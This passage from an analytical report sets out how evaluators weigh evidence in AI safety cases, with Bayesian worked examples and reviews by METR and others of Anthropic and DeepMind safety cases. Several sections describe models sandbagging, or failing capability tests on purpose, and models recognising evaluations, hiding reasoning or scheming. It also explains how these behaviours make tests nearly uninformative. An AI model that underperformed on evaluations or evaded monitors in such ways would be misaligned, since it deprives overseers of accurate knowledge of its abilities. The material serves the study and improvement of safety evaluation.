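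### Tests that overlap

Suppose the model fails eleven such tests. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result does not help to predict another once the evaluator knows whether the model has the capability, she can multiply the eleven ratios of about 2.4 together. Using unrounded ratios, the product is about 13,600. If she started from even odds, the probability that the model lacks the capability is now 99.99%.

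But suppose nine of the eleven are near copies, with the same task and a few changed details. A model that fails one will almost certainly fail the other eight for the same reason, so the nine together count as one test. With the other two, the evaluator has three tests' worth of evidence. The ratio falls to about 13 and the probability to about 93%. That leaves about a 7% chance that the model is dangerous, more than 900 times the figure she got by counting all eleven separately.

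Overlap is usually partial. Statisticians estimate how many independent tests a set is worth by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar tests and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Nine tests in one group count as one test if their correlation is 1, and as 1.8 if it is 0.5. Kaur shows that even weak correlation matters in large groups. If a benchmark's prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The formula is approximate, and readers usually can't apply it because developers seldom publish the correlation.

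Testers can also overcount when a person attacks a model by hand. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. That trial may still be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so failure is nine times as likely if the model is safe. If each prompt in a fixed set would elicit harm from an unsafe model once in a thousand tries, and from a safe one half as often, about 4,400 prompts would have to elicit no harm to provide equally strong evidence. Evaluators should therefore consider how well a test distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones before counting the tests.

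### Models that hold back

These calculations assume that the model tries its best. A capable model that recognises a test may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose it does so nine times in ten and tries properly the rest of the time. Its chance of failing is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94, against 0.95 for a model that lacks the capability. The ratio is 1.01, so each failure provides almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

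| Situation | Chance that a capable model fails each test | Independent tests | Combined ratio | Probability that the model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.40 | 1 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Eleven independent failures | 0.40 | 11 | 13,600 | 99.99% |
| Eleven failures, nine of them near copies | 0.40 | 3 | 13 | 93% |
| Eleven failures, capable model holds back half the time | 0.70 | 11 | 29 | 97% |
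| Eleven failures, capable model holds back nine times in ten | 0.94 | 11 | 1.1 | 53% |

The last two rows treat each test as a separate decision by the model. If a capable model instead makes one decision for the whole set, with the same nine-in-ten chance of holding back, it will fail all eleven tests about 90% of the time. A model that lacks the capability will fail all eleven only 57% of the time, because it has eleven chances to succeed by luck. Failing every test would then be mild evidence that the model *has* the capability.

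Models now notice tests often enough for this to matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its latest results on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in the abstract that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

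The 96% does not measure how often the model holds back, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In that case, the ratio stays at 2.4. The evaluator needs to know how much the suspicion changes the result, and developers disclose little about this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. But the company gave almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

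When a model considers whether it is being tested, it isn't obvious whether the test will make it look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about this. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The study concerned obedience to warnings rather than hidden capabilities, but it gives evaluators a reason not to discount every test by the same amount.

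Evaluators also can't count on statistics to separate deliberate failure, or sandbagging, from real inability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) used a likelihood-ratio test in a toy model to compare the two explanations for a series of answers. The test worked almost perfectly when the safety rules allowed extremely dangerous outcomes in up to 12% of responses. Under the strictest rule, which allowed only one such response in the whole evaluation, the test could become almost useless. If real models behave similarly, sandbagging will be hardest to detect under the strictest safety standards.

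### Results that come from the testing software

A flaw in the testing software can also make a result equally likely whatever the model is like. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such flaws in their own work. They checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and seeing whether two models' scores changed only when they should. For example, changing a question's meaning should usually alter the answer, but changing its layout should not.

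On two benchmarks, one type of layout edit never reached the text that the scoring program used. The scores would have looked perfectly stable because the program was scoring the same question twice. A check elsewhere in the software suggested that nearly all the edits had worked. In another case, the program could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong, so an edit that changed the model's phrasing could look like a change in its ability to answer correctly. The researchers introduced another error while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only because they inspected the raw outputs.

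None of these errors would have been visible in the published scores. Li and colleagues therefore propose six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed, because the team had not yet fully implemented two of the checks. The study covers two small models and one team's code, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. An evaluator who cannot inspect the code and raw outputs should allow for possible errors by moving the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

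### Harms too rare to observe

The eleven tests concern whether a model can do something, but many safety claims are about how often a model causes harm. For those claims, the number of trials limits what a result with no observed harm can establish. If a model causes harm with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

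An evaluator who sees no harm in *n* trials can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate of harm. If the true rate were higher, at least one harm would have appeared more than 95% of the time. Seeing no harm on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives a bound of about one in 174. A model that answered a billion requests would cause about one harm even at a rate of one in a billion, and establishing that bound would take about three billion trials without harm.

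The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed measurably from ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type, but she knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Likelihood ratios show the same limit: a clean run of a given length is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model causes harm in 1% of responses or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is only 1.3, and at 0.001% and 0.0005% it is barely above 1.

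Which model an observed harm favours also depends on the rates being compared. When the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful response in 520 prompts favours the *safer* model by almost 7 to 1, because the riskier one would be expected to produce about five. At the lowest rates, one harmful response favours the riskier model by nearly 2 to 1 and is many times stronger evidence than a clean run. No fixed weight for passing the benchmark can therefore be right in both cases.

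For the rarest and worst harms, evaluators therefore need evidence other than clean runs. Engineers in older industries already work this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases tend to argue that a system is safe because testers found nothing wrong just before release. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the risk, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. But the likelihood ratio for evidence about development is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a set of safe and unsafe AI developers on which to measure it.

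### How doubts combine in an argument

The evaluator of a safety case must use her confidence in each of its many claims to decide how confident to be in its conclusion. Much of this work is finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* sorts defeaters by what they cast doubt on. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim cannot be true, such as a report that the model has already broken into a network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a fault in the program that scored the test. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accurate, as when the model failed the test on purpose.

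In terms of Bayes' rule, a rebutting defeater adds new evidence with its own likelihood ratio, while undermining and undercutting defeaters move the likelihood ratio of the existing evidence towards 1. Some researchers have measured confidence by how many of the known defeaters a developer has eliminated. This measure is a poor guide if defeaters differ in importance, since a case could score nine out of ten even if the one remaining defeater is enough to invalidate it.

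In Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety-critical systems, assessors first check that each step of the argument follows from its premises and then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The developer must resolve every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The assessors estimate how probable each claim is and combine the estimates only after these steps are complete.

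The right way to combine an assessor's levels of confidence in several supporting claims depends on how the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three supporting claims.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
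| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later steps once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| All address the same concern independently | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

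Two evaluators who agree about every piece of evidence could therefore arrive at 55% and 99.7%. In its August risk report, Anthropic combined its four lines of support on hidden misalignment in the way shown in the last row.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the calculation in the first row, the "sum of doubts", to an AI safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use, because it gives very low confidence in the conclusion of any long argument. They rework an example in which a company promises to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and take the AI system offline, all within a week. Assessors had given these steps confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum of doubts leaves no confidence in the promise. But each estimate assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, so the assessors could multiply the three, which gives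 22%.

When the dependencies are more complex, assessors can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability for each link. Bloomfield and Rushby use one to examine a software test whose answer key might itself be wrong. In their example, a correct program passes with probability 98.5% and an incorrect one with probability 33%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. Their starting assumptions already make the program 98.5% likely to be correct, so a pass raises that only to 99.5%. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test against makes the answer key more reliable and raises the ratio to about 7.5.

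Dempster-Shafer theory adds a way to record ignorance. An evaluator might assign 0.6 of her belief to "the model lacks the capability" and 0.1 to "it has the capability", leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Her belief that the model lacks the capability is then 0.6, and the plausibility of that claim is 0.9, the total if all the uncommitted belief went to it. A single probability of 50% could mean either that she has a lot of evenly balanced evidence or that she has none, and the theory distinguishes these cases. Its weakness is in combining sources, because the original rule requires them to be independent and researchers have proposed many replacements without settling on one.

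### Whether the numbers can be trusted

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, including five that use Bayesian networks and six that use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives. Most came with a worked example that gave a sensible answer, but only two came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then varied them to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They had not managed to reproduce an example for two of the other three, so those two can't be said to have passed.

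One of Graydon and Holloway's cases concerns a system that is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Confidence in the system should collapse if the list is probably incomplete. But when they cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another case, a method averaged two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% and got 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. A developer could exploit such a method by dividing its best evidence into more pieces.

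Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 such arguments would fail at the logical stage, before the calculation, because no assessor would accept as true a claim in which she had 0.01% confidence. Their own formula would also give a sensible result, because it multiplies by confidence in the list. They call the splitting example contrived, since each tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. They see the numbers mainly as a way to find weak points and compare arguments, not as a replacement for judgement.

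The reply deals with the extreme cases but doesn't resolve the moderate ones, where Bloomfield and Rushby's own formulas can give odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. The formula then multiplies this by the assessor's 90% confidence that the two methods are independent and adequate, giving 89.5%. Adding the second method therefore lowers confidence below the 95% from testing alone, even though a lack of independence would not make the testing any worse.

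The formula for independent support can also err in the other direction. If two sources each leave an evaluator at 50%, the formula combines them to give 75%. But if she started at even odds, neither source changed her estimate, and under Bayes' rule she should stay at 50%. The earlier logical checks ought to exclude evidence that weak, but the formula then depends on them because it cannot exclude such evidence itself.

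Graydon and Holloway mainly complained that nobody had shown, by controlled experiment or historical study, that engineers who use these methods make better decisions. Worked examples can't show this, and Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in their network were "plucked from the air". The engineers whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about confidence scores. When Bloomfield and others reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, they gave verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios, partly because the evidence overlapped (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

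For now, the numbers are more useful for criticism than for approval. An evaluator may be unable to defend 0.40 as the exact failure rate of a capable model, but she can still work out that her conclusion holds at 0.60 but not at 0.94. She then knows to ask the developer about sandbagging before asking for more tests.

### How much confidence the possible harm demands

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that a system is safe, but whether that probability is high enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Kaur shows that the evaluator minimises the expected loss if she approves the model only when the odds that it is safe are at least *L* to 1.

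Suppose the model in the running example is safe if it lacks the capability. If an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a delay, the odds of 13 to 1 from three independent tests are enough to justify release. If it is a hundred times as bad, she needs six independent failures, and if it is a million times as bad, she needs sixteen. The required number grows much more slowly than the stakes because each independent failure multiplies the odds.

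Other industries require more evidence where the stakes are higher. Civil aviation, for example, sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be, and developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives. AI has no agreed value for *L*, and estimates of the harm from a catastrophe, or from delaying a useful model, would differ enormously.

The stakes do not change the weight of any piece of evidence. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 whether the capability could crash a website or a power grid. If two evaluators see the same three independent failures and one approves the model while the other rejects it, they may agree about the evidence and disagree only about *L*. They may also have started from different odds. An evaluator who began at odds of 9 to 1 that the model had the capability, perhaps because its predecessor did, would end up only about 60%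 confident that the model lacked it.

An evaluator who trusts each test less *because* the stakes are high is making a mistake. If she has already set a high bar, she counts the same caution twice. She may also misdirect the developer, since a test she has marked down for the wrong reason may be the one most worth repeating in a new form.

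## Published reviews of single safety cases: what decided the verdict

Few evaluators have published their reasons for accepting or rejecting a developer's safety case. METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and another team reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind in April 2026. The reviewers usually accepted the developer's conclusion but not all of the argument for it, and some of the evidence that persuaded them was not in the report or safety case they were reviewing.

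### October 2025: Claude Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Their three general claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations. They also considered nine ways a model might do harm and argued that each contributed little risk.

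METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence for each major claim clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. The first two were rated "sufficient", "non-critical" (at least one significant problem, but none that threatens the main conclusion) or "critical". METR assessed 16 claims and rated none of them critical. It found significant problems with five, agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two. METR worked on the review from 20 August to late October.

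These headings would suit a review of almost any argument, so a developer cannot learn from them whether METR prefers tests of the model, evidence about safeguards or a record of incidents. The detailed comments are more informative because they show which evidence METR discounted.

Anthropic cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its instructions as a sign that its abilities were limited. METR thought this was barely any evidence about how reliably the model could carry out complex tasks, because a very capable model might be just as easy to trick. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors had found flaws that researchers had deliberately planted in a model. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the flaws were common and easy to trigger. It thought the trials were little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch rare or subtle problems.

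In one case METR disputed a factual claim without changing its verdict. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone spent heavily on the surrounding software, but added that a model that could do this would still be far too weak to pose a risk of sabotage.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much clean alignment tests could establish. Anthropic expected a model with bad motives to reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might have such motives without writing much about them, and that the model's awareness of being tested might distort the results more than Anthropic allowed. Both doubts make a clean result weaker evidence that a model lacks bad motives. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, with slightly less confidence,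 because Opus 4's capabilities were limited and because of METR's experience with earlier models.

The model's limited capabilities therefore gave the safety case much of the support that the alignment tests could not. That support disappears as models improve. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic no longer made unreliability at complex tasks one of its main claims about misalignment. It argued instead that its models were unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, a claim that is harder for an outsider to check.

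### What METR learned by asking

Some of the evidence in the 2025 review existed only because METR asked for it. Early on, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly during training. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

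Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable whatever it goes on to do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the original report would have given the written reasoning too much weight.

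METR also tried to check the answers independently by asking to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's replies, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it considered them important for judging the model's abilities. METR could publish the checklist's questions but not the answers, so readers have to trust METR on the checklist.

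One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most. METR wanted the company to identify the evidence that would change the conclusion if it had come out differently or proved wrong. A reviewer who knows how much weight the developer gives each piece of evidence can spend her time on what the conclusion depends on, instead of spreading it evenly over everything in the file.

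### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

METR's doubts about the alignment tests had become more concrete when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and inferred that there might be more that nobody had detected. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test awareness in more depth. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and was more confident of this because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability.

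If Opus 4.6 had misbehaved often, or had been far more capable than Anthropic believed, some of its many users would probably have noticed within weeks. The lack of such reports is therefore reasonable evidence against both possibilities. It is much weaker evidence against the danger Anthropic's report addressed, that the model's actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. Harm of that kind might not have been visible by March even if it had already begun.

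METR's remark is unusual because reviewers rarely say how their verdict would change if one piece of evidence were missing. But "less confident" could mean anything from a small adjustment to a different conclusion. The remark also shows that the date of a review can affect its result. If METR had reviewed the same file before release, it would have had less reason to agree, even though the model and Anthropic's tests would have been the same.

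### May 2026: automated research

METR's next review covered a different part of Anthropic's case, the argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how the model was used inside the company.

METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised the results.

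The missing answer probably matters less for the arithmetic than as a sign of how carefully the data were handled. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all ten say no. The company can be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of its staff would say yes. If one of the ten had left the answer blank, the limit would rise only to 28%. If 100 employees had been asked and all had said no, it would be 3%. The small sample therefore weakens the result far more than the miscount does. However, someone who skips a question may have been unsure, and a reviewer who finds one such error has reason to look for others.

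A larger survey sample would not correct for employees who misjudge what a model can do. METR recommended better framing and more detailed answer options as well as more respondents. It also suggested that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence, including some that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that no survey result could have filled. The argument focused on full automation of research, but AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, which could also be dangerous.

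METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic planned some changes to the report in response, and METR updated its review to take them into account. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

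### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

METR's position in May is consistent, because a reviewer can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion if she has other evidence for it. But a reader who sees only that the reviewer agreed with the conclusion may give the developer credit for evidence the reviewer collected.

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a model is safe and will accept the claim at 20 to 1 or better. The developer's survey has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her own tests have a ratio of 8, and the lack of worrying public reports has a ratio of 3. If these are independent, the odds rise to 1.5 × 8 × 3 = 36 to 1, and she accepts the claim. The developer's survey doesn't change her decision, because the odds would be 24 to 1 without it. If she left out her own tests instead, the odds would be only 4.5 to 1, and she would reject the claim.

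METR's agreement with the company's conclusion can reasonably reassure members of the public who want to know whether the current model is dangerous. A regulator deciding how far to trust the company's future assessments should pay more attention to METR's criticism, because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor argument may be wrong about its next model.

The outside evidence may not be available next time either. Anthropic's August 2026 report also covers unreleased models, which have no public record, so to assess them a reviewer has to rely on her own tests and whatever the company shows her.

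Some reviewers judge only the documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that system card, in which Anthropic describes the models and reports its tests of them, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with similar documents from OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian research centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not set out to evaluate the models. This limited scope makes it clear that a good mark is not a finding that a model is safe, but it leaves the question most people care about unanswered.

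### April 2026: Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explained how the reviewers weighed the evidence in much more detail than METR did. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a model would need two things to cause such harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that the model did not meet these requirements.

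Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or around four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but was otherwise little involved. Each reviewer first read the case alone, and two later weighed the evidence.

For every claim, the reviewers considered the likelihood ratio of the test results, but instead of publishing a number they chose among five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They did this because the tests overlapped, they thought any figures would be highly subjective, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would hold in real use.

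| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real-world scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

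The claims about how Gemini did on the tests received moderate grades, while both claims about its general abilities received weak ones. Gemini would probably fail the tests if it lacked situational awareness, but it might also fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Or it might do better in real use, where it could have a memory, more tools and information from earlier sessions. These possibilities matter little to the claim that Gemini failed the tests, but a great deal to the claim that it lacks the ability, because a model with the ability could fail for the same reasons.

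The eleven awareness tests also provided less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not complete its task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and one involved information stored in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore counted about three distinct tests. DeepMind defined situational awareness as knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking new information, but it did not argue that its tests covered all three.

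The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really informative, and they describe two others slightly inconsistently. In one appendix, they say the results of those two are hardly more likely if the model lacks stealth than under several other explanations, which makes them almost neutral. In another, they call the same tests weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but it shows that even a short list of grades leaves room for judgement.

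The two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles. But they said "the outputs were not directly useful", and recommended the exercise only if time permits. The grades were probably not useful because they could not have changed the verdict. The team made six criticisms of DeepMind's reliance on tests, including that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, and held that any one of them, if strong enough, would defeat the argument.

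The team also noted that other industries typically require a system that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that testing a system only from the outside cannot establish this. DeepMind's kind of evidence would have fallen short of that standard even if every grade in the table had been "strong". The team wanted evidence about how the company develops, updates and oversees its models as well as about how the models behave.

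The reviewers judged the safety case as if a deployment decision depended on it, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make that decision or had written it only as research. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of developers who want to show that it is. Both choices are defensible, but they make an unfavourable verdict more likely. The reviewers said that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

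The reviewers' own evidence has weak points too. They cited two software accidents to dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Because DeepMind had not defined severe harm, the reviewers adopted a definition that included financial losses above $1 billion. The CrowdStrike failure meets that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's reported loss is less than half of it.

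METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's argument, Barrett and colleagues, had similar doubts about tests but reached different verdicts. METR was somewhat less confident because a model might have recognised its tests. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind's failure to rule out sandbagging could defeat the whole argument. Much of this difference arose because METR asked whether the risk was low given everything it knew, while Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's argument justified its conclusion. METR, too, answered no when it considered whether Anthropic's argument about automated research was adequate.

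### Claude Mythos 5.1 and biological risk

Reviewers who see only public documents have less evidence than either of these teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the highly specialised experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

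In a short review of the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed that this was the likely answer but criticised almost everything that supported it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, to judge the quality of the model's advice. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that, in one automated test, the people Anthropic compared with the model had two to ten times its resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

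The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of these risks before release, although it had given independent evaluators access to a similar version of the model for evaluations in other areas. They recommended that a third party at least examine the non-public data and question the company.

Unlike METR in May, these reviewers ran no tests of their own. Their agreement with Anthropic's conclusion adds little independent support because it rested largely on the expert judgements that they considered too few and too subjective. Their criticisms are more useful, because a reader can check the number of experts or the resources allowed in a test without access to secret information.

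### The reviews of October and November 2026

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different conditions. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review of the section on misalignment "relatively lightweight". After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made minor changes but kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The earlier reviews reached much the same verdict.

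METR had far more evidence for the November review of automated research. It studied internal company data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI caused much of the increase. In May METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this kind of partial speed-up, which became the main subject of METR's investigation by November.

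METR judged that, for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the risk was low but the early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described her colleagues' investigation as a reader, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The two statements may not conflict, because METR's verdict was about July and Cotra was writing after the investigation had finished. But Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide between them.

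Anthropic also set the threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report. Two reviewers could therefore agree on how much AI speeds up the company's research but disagree about whether that speedup crosses the threshold, if they interpret the company's wording differently.

### How the cases compare

The table sets out what each group of reviewers said it was assessing and the evidence that appears to have decided the verdict.

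| Review | Stated headings | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Adequacy of information, analytical rigour, agreement | Risk is low | Opus 4's limited abilities; experience with earlier models |
| METR, March 2026 | Adequacy of information, analytical rigour, disagreements | Risk is very low; several supporting claims are weak | Partly the weeks of public use without a major incident |
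| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Scope, logic, theory, weight of evidence, remaining doubts | DeepMind's argument does not justify its conclusion | Unresolved defeaters; a standard that tests alone cannot meet |
| METR, May 2026 | Adequacy of information, analytical rigour | Risk is very low; the report's evidence is inadequate | METR's own tests; no public reports of automated research |
| Outside review of Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Expert evaluations, automated tests, third-party assessment | Model probably does not cross the threshold | The judgements of Anthropic's few experts |
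| METR, November 2026 | Level of risk, early-warning threshold | Risk was low; threshold plausibly crossed | Non-public company data, some of it redacted |

METR used much the same headings in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, but different evidence decided each verdict. A developer that prepared its file from the headings would know that METR wanted clear evidence and sound reasoning, but not that a few uneventful weeks after release could influence the verdict, or that METR's own tests could justify a conclusion that the company had failed to support.

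Calculating revealed weights from these cases would be a mistake. METR concluded that the risk was low in every one of its reviews, so there are no differences in that verdict for the evidence to explain. The reviewers' stated reasons may also be incomplete, even when they are honest. And Anthropic never submitted stronger alignment tests or a better survey for Opus 4.6, so nobody knows what METR would have concluded from them.

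METR had much wider access in November than in May and was more doubtful about Anthropic's position, but it is hard to tell whether the access was the reason. It may have uncovered problems that the company's own report would not have revealed. But the models had also become more capable and Anthropic had changed its threshold, so the access may have made little difference.

The cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic agreed to METR's reviews and supplied the confidential material, while DeepMind made its safety case public. Companies that do neither are missing, and their evidence may be worse. Scripps News reports that METR accepts donations but no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models for its research. It has little obvious financial reason to favour a developer, but it needs developers to keep cooperating.

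Reviewers can also change the report they are judging. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected some of them before publication, so its grades apply to a report that METR had helped to improve. For each of its March and May 2026 reviews, METR published one assessment of the report as first received and another that accounted for later changes, and recommended that readers use the original assessment. These pairs of assessments come closest to showing how the same reviewer responds to different versions of a report, but Anthropic changed several things at once, and METR had formed an opinion before it saw the changes.

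## Public ratings of AI companies: what the scores reveal about the weights

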